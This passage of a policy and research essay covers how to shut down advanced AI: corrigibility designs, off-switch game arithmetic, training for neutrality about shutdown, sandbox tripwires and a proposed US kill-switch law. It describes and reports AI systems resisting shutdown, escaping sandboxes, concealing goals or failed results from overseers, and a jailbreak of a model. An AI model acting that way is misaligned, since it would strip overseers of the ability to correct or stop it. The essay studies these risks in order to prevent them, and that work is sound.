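CNAS mainly replies that a licence need not be a secret back door, since the owner would know about it and the authority would not need to see what the chip was doing. CNAS (2024) added that chip controls can be designed well or badly, and cited as a good example Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, which helps deter theft. This answers the part of Nvidia's objection about secrecy but not the part about a single point of failure, because the wrong people could still gain control of a switch that is publicly known.

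Limiting the scheme to data-centre chips would reduce the damage by excluding the chips in most scanners, cars and game consoles on Nvidia's list. But hospitals also rely on software that runs in data centres.

Sharing control would address the single point of failure more directly. Suppose three authorities each hold a key, and a chip needs signatures from any two. A thief would have to steal two keys, and no government could stop the chips alone. If each key had an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance of losing at least two would be 0.7%. The same calculation applies to two authorities withholding licences for bad reasons. If each authority had an independent 90% chance of agreeing to a stop in an emergency, at least two would agree 97% of the time. On these assumptions, shared control is less open to abuse than a single authority and more reliable in an emergency.

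However, the three authorities may not be independent. If they all ran the same software, one flaw could expose every key. Allied governments might also act together for political reasons, and rivals might refuse to agree on anything. Persuading a second authority would also slow the response.

The objection is therefore strong against a secret switch in every chip under one government's control, and considerably weaker against a published scheme for data-centre chips with shared keys. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether engineers can build such a scheme securely. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing chips, and governments could run a similar contest for a prototype licensing module before any law required one. They should include capable AI systems among the attackers, since the module would have to withstand them. If the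 attackers kept defeating the module, governments would do better to rely on cloud accounts and circuit breakers, which they will need anyway for the chips already installed.

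## Designing AI systems that accept shutdown

An external switch has to work every time against any system that tries to defeat it, so a system with no reason to resist shutdown would be easier to stop. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called such a system *corrigible*, meaning that it does not interfere when its operators correct it or shut it down. They preferred this to restraints because a capable system that gains from resisting may keep finding ways around them. They compared such restraints to building a cooler into a toaster because it burns bread.

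They set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when people press the button.
2. It does not try to stop them from pressing it.
3. It does not try to get them to press it.
4. Any other system it builds also obeys the button.
5. Apart from that, it does its job as well as it can.

Soares and colleagues could not find a design that met all five requirements. Researchers have since proposed several other designs, but each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real model.

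### Compensating the agent

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An AI planning to betray people would first have to take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as continuing to run, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan that ignores them is simpler, and the person could still detonate them.

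Soares and colleagues proved that it is hard to choose a fixed reward for shutting down that makes an agent indifferent to shutdown. If the reward is too low, the agent will use resources to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent will use resources to get the button pressed, and might do harm to provoke people into pressing it. The right amount also changes over time, since an agent that starts out indifferent gains a reason to stay on if it wins a lottery.

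Armstrong's solution is a compensation that adjusts automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent takes an action *a*, people either press the button or don't, and the agent then acts once more. Its score is

- *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button
- *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

where *U*ₙ measures how well it does its job, *U*ₛ measures how well it shuts down, and the compensation is

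*f*(*a*) = (expected *U*ₙ if nobody presses) − (expected *U*ₛ if somebody does).

If the agent expects a score of 100 from doing its job and 10 from shutting down, it receives 90 in compensation when people press the shutdown button, so it expects 100 either way. It will therefore not give up any of its score to change the chance that they press the button. Once they have pressed it, the compensation is fixed, so the agent can improve its score only by shutting down properly.

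But the agent also gains nothing from having a button that works. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose software that ignores the shutdown button is slightly cheaper to write:

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 100 | 101 |
| Value if somebody does, before compensation | 10 | −1,000 |
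| Compensation | 90 | 1,101 |
| Value if somebody does, after compensation | 100 | 101 |

Machines that keep running after an emergency stop would be a disaster, but the compensation grows enough to cancel it out. The agent therefore saves the one unit, no matter how likely people are to press the button or how much damage would follow. This is a serious flaw now that AI agents write much of the code at the companies that run them, possibly including parts of their own emergency stops.

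The compensated agent also has an incentive to get its shutdown button pressed when events go badly. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected score if the button is not pressed then rises to 10, and the agent receives that amount as compensation even when the coin lands tails. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

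Soares and colleagues thought this second problem might be fixable by basing the compensation on what would have happened in the same circumstances if nobody had pressed the button. After tails, that outcome is worth 0, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm.

They considered the first problem harder, because the compensation that cancels out the harm is also what makes the agent indifferent. They also left open how much effort an agent should devote to keeping its button working, since an agent with no limit might waste valuable resources checking the button repeatedly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes ranking the shutdown instruction strictly above the agent's other aims and keeping the two sets of preferences independent. As Perez notes, this works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the change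 to a safe state. On a building site, for example, halting every machine at once may be dangerous.

Indifference to shutdown is still better than resistance. A compensated agent neglects its shutdown button when maintaining it takes resources, but it will not spend resources to disable the button. Operators could therefore make up for much of the neglect by inspecting every new system themselves, though they would have to keep inspecting as the agent changed. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to remain indifferent in most circumstances, but warned that this was not guaranteed and that the AI might find other ways to undermine the purpose of its indifference.

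### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot can take this as evidence that it was probably about to do something bad, so given its goal, it should let them press it.

Suppose a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, and the person knows which.

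- Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot therefore has a positive reason to keep its off-switch working, which a compensated agent lacks. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off.

This advantage shrinks if the robot is more confident or the person makes mistakes. Let *p* be the robot's confidence that the action is good, and *q* the chance that the person makes the wrong decision. Acting at once is then worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *q*). When *p* is at least one half, waiting is better by

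10(1 − *p* − *q*).

| Robot's confidence | Person never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −2 |

A negative number means that the robot does better by disabling its switch. It should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. At even odds, a person's mistakes reduce the advantage of waiting, but they reverse it only if the person is wrong more than half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake, but the pattern is similar. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off-switch.

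The table suggests that the incentive will weaken as AI improves, because better models will be more confident about what people want while people will keep making mistakes. If a robot's confidence is justified, overriding people's decisions may be good for them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a robot that acts on people's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys, when people are not perfectly rational. But people most need the switch when a robot is confident and wrong, which is also when it has the least reason to leave the switch alone.

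The robot might also be able to get the same information elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* points out that it may then prefer to disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and decide for itself. In the +10 or −10 case, the robot would expect 5 if it could learn the answer reliably without losing any value, but only 4 if it waited for a person who errs 10% of the time.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot sometimes avoids shutdown even though the person is perfectly rational, because each knows things the other doesn't. For instance, a robot that knows an alarming reading comes from a broken sensor may expect the person to shut it down by mistake. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make the robot defer less often.

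All these results assume a robot that already aims at what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building one "a difficult open problem". Soares and colleagues give an example of how uncertainty can fail without that aim. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The system would be unsure how to satisfy people but would have no doubt that satisfaction is all that matters. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

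A defender could reply that designers should make the system uncertain about its whole purpose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. The paper therefore warns against machine-learning methods that ignore uncertainty. But a system that keeps learning from people becomes less uncertain, so designers would have to make sure it was never more confident than its evidence justified.

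### Learning without learning to avoid interruption

The agents considered so far reason about their switch, but a system that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruption without reasoning about it. As Perez recounts, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2016 that such a system may learn to disable the button if people keep interrupting it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, they asked which learning algorithms avoid this.

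Suppose a delivery robot can cross a lawn or take the road. A delivery is worth 10 across the lawn and 8 by road. Half the time that the robot is on the lawn, a gardener makes it turn back, and it earns 0. Two standard algorithms learn different things from this:

| Algorithm | How it values the lawn | Value it learns | Route it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | By what the robot actually does next, including when the gardener forces it to turn back | 5 | Road |
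| Q-learning | By the best thing the robot could do next | 10 | Lawn |

The robot using SARSA learns to stay away from the place where people interrupt it. It would also learn to block the gardener's signal if it could, because that would raise the value of the lawn from 5 to 10. The robot using Q-learning already assigns the lawn a value of 10, so it would gain nothing from blocking the signal. Orseau and Armstrong therefore count Q-learning as *safely interruptible*. SARSA would qualify with a small change that makes it learn from the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the gardener forced on it.

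This works only if the system treats an interruption as a change to its own action, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes as key to the method. If the gardener cut the robot's motor instead, even a robot using Q-learning would learn that trying to deliver across the lawn often fails, and it would learn to use the road.

The result also covers only what a system learns from interruptions it survives, since a permanent shutdown leaves it no chance to learn. It does not cover a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about off-switches before anyone interrupts it and can infer that being stopped would prevent it from finishing a task. A safely interruptible agent, like a compensated one, also has no reason to repair a broken switch.

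Developers usually train language-model agents with algorithms that reinforce whatever the agent did in runs that scored well. If interrupted runs score badly, this training can discourage whatever led to the interruption. Developers could leave those runs out, but if staff mostly interrupt runs that are going wrong, the remaining runs make risky behaviour look more successful than it is.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

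Thornley's theorems about shutdown rely on the assumption that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley proposes training agents that violate this assumption by having preferences only between *trajectories* (the possible courses of an agent's life up to shutdown) of the same length. For example, an agent that discovers facts would prefer four facts to three if it shut down at the same time in both cases. But it would have no preference between shutting down early with three facts and shutting down late with four, or even a hundred.

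"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent is also *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up to change the chance of an earlier or later shutdown. When it compares two options, it adds up how well it would do for each possible length of time before shutdown and ignores how likely each length is.

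| | Leave the button alone | Pay to interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 50% | 10% |
| Facts found if shutdown is early | 4 | 3 |
| Facts found if shutdown is late | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of facts | 7 | 8.4 |
| Sum that a neutral agent compares | 14 | 12 |

An ordinary agent interferes with the shutdown button because it expects to find more facts on average that way. The neutral agent leaves the button alone because interfering would mean finding one fact fewer, whether its run is short or long. If interfering took no effort, the neutral agent might do it at random, but resisting shutdown nearly always takes some effort.

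One objection is that an agent like this could be exploited. It could swap an early shutdown with four facts for a late one with three, because it has no preference between them. For the same reason, it could then swap the late shutdown for an early one with three facts, leaving it worse off than when it started. A capable agent might foresee this and fill in its missing preferences, some of which would give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this loss just by making a plan and sticking to it.

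#### Training the agent to choose at random

The training method repeats the same task many times and lowers the reward for choosing the same length too often. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, who include Thornley, use small boards on which an agent collects coins before it shuts down. On one board, it can reach a coin worth 2 in the time available, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. The reward for a coin is

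λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where

- *c* is the value of the coin, and *m* the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose
- *i* is the number of the current run, and *k* the number of lengths available
- *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length
- λ is a number between 0 and 1, which the team set at 0.9.

Dividing by *m* makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. Suppose the agent has chosen the long length eight times in ten runs and the short one twice. Choosing long again multiplies its reward by 0.9³, or about 0.73, while choosing short multiplies it by 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can. The team had proved this in earlier work and first tested the method on very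 simple agents.

A later version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, applies the method to two small language models. The team trained them on 2,048 written problems, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run, then tested them on new kinds of task. In a harder test of 500 problems, the models could choose to make a later shutdown more likely. This choice raised their expected score overall but lowered it for each possible run length, so a neutral agent would reject it.

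| | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Problems on which paying was the most likely answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The second row is the most important because the team had trained the models only to choose randomly between lengths, not to refuse to pay. They still became about half as likely to pay, as Thornley's theory predicts, but rates of 23% and 30% are well above zero. An operator who always used the model's most likely answer would see almost no interference, while one who sampled its answers with the usual randomness would see interference in roughly a quarter of cases.

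Control tests suggest that the two models learned somewhat different rules. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this would improve its score at every length, as a neutral agent should. Llama became reluctant to do so even then, so it may have learned a rule closer to "leave shutdown alone". That rule might be safe, but it differs from the property Thornley's theory describes. Both models have only eight billion weights, and the team measured the probabilities they gave to written options without testing what they would do with real tools.

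#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that this training makes agents less useful. On the board with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects 4, while the trained agent averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the trained one would average 51. Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which holds that you are better off keeping the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument leaves out the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, and the trained agent similarly ignores how its own choices affect how long it runs.

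Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they score an agent only against the best possible result for the run length it chose. By that measure, agents trained with their method did 11% or 18% better than ordinary agents on new boards, depending on the algorithm. In response to the broader objection, the team argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, because such agents pursue their goals while treating the chance of shutdown at each moment as fixed. The team has not yet tested this.

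The method is meant to stop agents from delaying shutdown to achieve more, so some loss of usefulness is unavoidable. But the training might also discourage useful self-maintenance, such as a robot making a detour to recharge. Operators could take over some of that work by scheduling the recharging themselves.

A neutral agent ignores how likely each length is, so it may also give too much weight to remote possibilities. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that such an agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose an agent that is about to shut down can either find five facts now, or find four and prepare to find ten more in the one-in-a-million case that the shutdown fails. It prepares to survive because it compares five facts with fourteen.

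That paper proposes training an agent to plan as if it could reject any shutdown request without penalty, but to accept the request when it comes. Such an agent has no reason to prevent requests, because it plans as if they could not affect it. The method can be applied to any goal, and an extension covers new agents that the original agent creates. However, shutdown then depends on the agent accepting the request, even though it has planned as if it would not have to.

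Neutrality does not guarantee that an agent will build only systems that obey shutdown. When a reader raised this, one of the researchers agreed but replied that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral. A neutral agent would probably have to run its own training process to build a capable agent that was not neutral, and people could watch for that. It would also not give anything up to hide what it was doing. This answer is better than the one available under utility indifference, but it is weaker at companies where agents already run training as part of their job.

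Thornley intends neutrality as a backup to training models to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. He hopes it will be easier to instil reliably, because the rule is simple and trainers can easily see how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether neutrality carries over to new situations better than the alternatives.

### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI the main goal of shutting itself down. The AI would pursue its second goal, doing useful work, only if it couldn't shut itself down.

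The AI runs inside two *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what it can do. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability dangerous enough to worry people would also let the AI escape it. A simple button that shuts the AI down is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one, which is much stronger. For example, the developers could set up a public web page and tell the AI that visiting it triggers a shutdown. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access would then visit the page. To detect an ability to manipulate people, the developers could set puzzles about how people think that are easier than manipulating someone.

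Unlike most ways of stopping an AI system, this one does not depend on people noticing a problem and being willing to act. In July, OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days before the company's monitoring raised the alarm. An agent with Conitzer's goal would have ended its own run as soon as it reached the internet. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, makes a similar proposal and describes the AI's goal of shutting down as a "tripwire" for dangerous capabilities.

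The goal creates dangers of its own, and Conitzer discusses many of them:

| Danger | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The AI shuts itself down destructively, or first creates other AIs to make sure that it stays off | Make the button the quickest and easiest way, and tell the AI that people prefer it |
| It spends all its time trying to escape | Arrange the task so that, after a short attempt, working is the better choice |
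| People come to depend on it, and it then finds a way out | Use puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never |
| It helps similar AIs to shut down, reasoning that they will do the same for it | Define the goal as shutting down without help from other AIs |
| After each shutdown, people strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it | Study what happened before restarting, though nothing forces people to |

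Goldstein and Robinson consider a major challenge that they attribute to Soares and colleagues. An AI that wants to shut down but cannot reach the button may manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. Conitzer answers that an AI able to manipulate people should find it easier to leave the inner sandbox. But misbehaving takes less skill than escaping. An AI might delete a customer's files because it expects its operators to switch it off in response. The operators would then have to either reward the behaviour by switching it off or leave a harmful system running.

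In another version of the proposal, the AI's only goal is to be shut down, and people promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable amount of work. The AI then has less reason to misbehave to get itself shut down, because good work has the same result. But the AI has to trust the promise, and causing harm could still get it shut down sooner.

Conitzer also sets out what would have to be true for the design to guarantee safety:

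1. Any dangerous AI has more of every relevant ability than is needed to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Before developers try a dangerous AI, they fully test one that is able to escape but not yet dangerous.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AI at once.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. Conitzer calls them strong and presents them mainly to show how much could go wrong. The second fails if a new model is suddenly much more capable than the last. The fourth is doubtful because in July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering that agents had broken into an internal service. Conitzer recommends the design only as an addition to other safety measures.

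### Correcting the design in time

People have to build any of these properties into a system and then check whether they succeeded, but an agent with the wrong goal may have a reason to hide it. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing one goal will usually do badly at that goal if its programmers replace it with another, so the agent has an incentive to make them believe it already has the goal they intended. They argue that researchers should therefore work out how to make systems accept correction before building ones that can resist or deceive people.

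A weak model with the same flaw is much less dangerous, because people are more likely to notice the flaw and can still retrain the model. Today's small experiments are therefore useful even though their models could not resist shutdown. They can show whether a training method produces the intended property in new situations, and whether that property becomes more or less reliable as models get larger.

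Developers would have to repeat the checks after every round of training, since even ordinary-looking data can change how a model responds to shutdown. They would also need more than one kind of check, because a model that passes one could fail another. For example, Biyani and colleagues measured whether models obey a request to stop, while Cullen and colleagues measured whether models give something up to influence when they shut down.

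A model that passes both tests might still resist shutdown. Even thousands of runs without a failure can't rule out rare resistance, and they show only how the model behaves in situations like those tested. They are even weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested.

Acceptance of shutdown also has to persist when AI systems train their successors. If each new generation had an independent 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that it lasted ten generations would be about 60%. People could improve those odds by testing each generation before it trained the next, but testing takes time, and companies use AI to develop new systems partly because it is faster.

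Developers would therefore do best to finish these checks before giving a model the access it would need to resist, such as permission to train other models or change its own monitoring. The external stop has to be reliable during testing, because a failed test helps only if people can still shut the model down, retrain it and test it again. A developer that delays the checks until a model can copy its own weights might be unable to correct the model if it fails them.

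## Legal powers to order a shutdown

A US government order has already led a company to withdraw AI models worldwide. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the withdrawal in Fortune at 12:25 the next morning, so it took Anthropic about seven hours at most.

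Those seven hours cover only the shutdown itself. David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", says the administration had already asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Once the letter came, the company obeyed, although it thought the order was mistaken. A developer that went to court instead, or had lost control of its model, might have taken much longer.

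The order also restricted who could use the models but did not prohibit running them. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, and its American staff could presumably have kept running both models inside the company. Such a power would do little against a rogue deployment in an AI company's own data centres.

The US Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). Rasser (2026) counts 18 days that the model was offline, and argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing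 Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States uses blunt tools when a concern comes up because it has no trusted, standard way to judge the risks of leading models or choose a proportionate remedy.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department restrict exports of technology that matters to national security. Commerce uses these letters to notify a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, since it applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including in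 the United States.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order also covered citizens of every other country, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses worried it. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

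Lawyers disagree about what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the person receives the technology.

| What the "export" might be | Argument for controlling it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them |
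| Dangerous answers | An answer might contain information needed to build a cyber-weapon | This may not justify blocking every other answer |
| Any use of the model | Rivals can copy some of its abilities by training on its answers | Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service, and has said that merely potential access does not count |

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that remote use of a model is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. The essay in the Harvard Law Review is more sceptical, calling the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion Legaltech, a company, sued over the order on 23 June, but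 Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the question undecided.

Doubtful legal authority can delay an emergency shutdown, because a developer that believes an order is unlawful may challenge it in court and keep the model running in the meantime. There was no such delay in June, when Anthropic complied within hours.

### A decision without a standard

Rozenshtein's main criticism is that no standard governed the decision. He calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts".

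The technical dispute was about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found one that could turn Fable 5 into a cyber-weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would essentially halt new releases of leading models.

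There was no agreed procedure for finding out who was right. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, asks whether Washington now has a kill switch for any American AI company whenever somebody reports a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so such a power would have almost no limit.

The lack of a standard also made it hard to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that only ten days earlier the White House had chosen a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing. None of this proves that the government singled Anthropic out unfairly, but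 outsiders could have checked whether it did if Commerce had published a test and applied it to every developer.

Anthropic does not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. So the company and the administration agreed that someone should be able to stop a dangerous model, but disagreed about how to establish that it was dangerous.

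### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a power designed for this purpose. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. In the text that Lieu's office published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write a rule. Acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, the department would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to:

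- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as risky
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup. These could matter a great deal to a hospital or a power company, but the department could leave them all out of the final rule.

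The duties apply to a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. They apply to a company if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes weights for download might escape them, though it would find it hard to shut down the downloaded copies even if the law required it.

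A cost threshold also becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a model with a certain ability halved every year, a model as capable as today's $400 million model would cost $100 million in two years and fall outside the threshold. To account for this, the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

Before ordering a shutdown, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The homeland security secretary could then order any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model weights and records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then have to verify the company's compliance by audit, inspection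 or other means.

The bill requires someone other than the company to verify the stop. This is one of its best features, since OpenAI needed nine days in July to find the remaining copies of its models, but the bill sets no deadline for the check. Preserving the weights would also let the company restart the model later, though investigators may need them to find out what went wrong.

A more serious omission is that the bill does not require companies to test their stops. CISA's audit would come only after an order, when the stop should already have worked. The department could perhaps add regular drills to its rule, on the grounds that a company cannot "maintain" an ability it never checks. A company that found a technical defect would have 30 days to correct it before it counted as a violation, so companies would at least have little to fear from looking for faults.

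Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company just above the revenue threshold would owe a full year's AI revenue after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find the fine cheaper than withdrawing its main product. The government could also ask a court to make the company comply, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

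Under the bill, the company would keep the controls and carry out a shutdown order itself, rather than officials operating a remote switch. This avoids some of the security risks of building a remote stop into every chip. The Washington Examiner column *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that such a mandate would itself cause disaster. Companies would also need a reliable way to tell a genuine order from a forged one, which the bill does not mention.

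### An order only after an incident

The bill answers only half of the argument that people must secure shutdown early. Companies would have to build the technical means before anything went wrong, but the government could order a stop only after one of these had happened:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct the developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
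- the system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by obtaining unauthorised access to its own weights

Three of the four require no actual harm, so the government might not have to wait for a disaster. Concealment in particular might come well before any attempt to resist shutdown.

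A model's interference with a shutdown instruction is a less useful trigger for a government shutdown order, because the order would require the developer to do something it has already tried and failed to do. The order would still help if the developer had stopped trying, or if one copy had interfered while thousands of others were running normally and people could still stop them.

The government might usually have an incident to cite. Biyani and colleagues found that several leading models sometimes kept working after a verified request to stop. If that counts as interference, a company running thousands of agents could have a covered incident every day. A coding agent that cheats on a customer's task might also count as pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The secretary would then have broad discretion, limited mainly by the requirement that any action be proportionate to the incident.

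Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In the earlier illustration of how response times become too slow, a 15-day response is fast enough for only eight months, and reporting alone could take all 15 days, before officials decide or the company acts. The secretary could act without waiting for the report, but might have no other way to learn of an incident inside a company.

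The bill does not count any behaviour during red-teaming or other structured testing as an incident, and this is the biggest problem for early action. People are most likely to see the first signs of dangerous behaviour in tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, it found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. The bill would not let the US government order a shutdown based on such a finding.

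Excluding some test behaviour makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if every successful attempt counted as an incident. Congress could still protect testing by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. It could also let worrying test results trigger a milder response than a shutdown, such as a second evaluation by outsiders or a delay in release.

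### Whether the bill would have covered June or July

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the problems behind both the June order and the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill's text does not clearly cover either.

The concern in June was that people could misuse Fable 5 after bypassing its safeguards. The model had not resisted shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors, and nobody had reported serious damage. A tester had found the jailbreak, so the testing exclusion would probably apply as well. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so Commerce could send another letter over the same concern without meeting any of the bill's conditions.

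In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did happened during structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left theirs. This is a reasonable argument, but the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. On a strict reading, even an agent that did $100 million of damage to an outside company during a test would not have caused a covered incident.

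The exclusion also distinguishes oddly between testing and training. Agents in training at OpenAI had already reached the internet without permission in May. Training is not obviously a form of testing, so that less harmful behaviour may qualify as a covered incident more easily than the break-in.

Even if the bill had applied to all these events, the timing of the report would have depended on when OpenAI became aware of an incident.

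| When OpenAI became aware | Latest date for a report | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May, when an internal team noticed the agents' messages and internet access | About 10 June | Agents had not yet gained administrator access to the software service |
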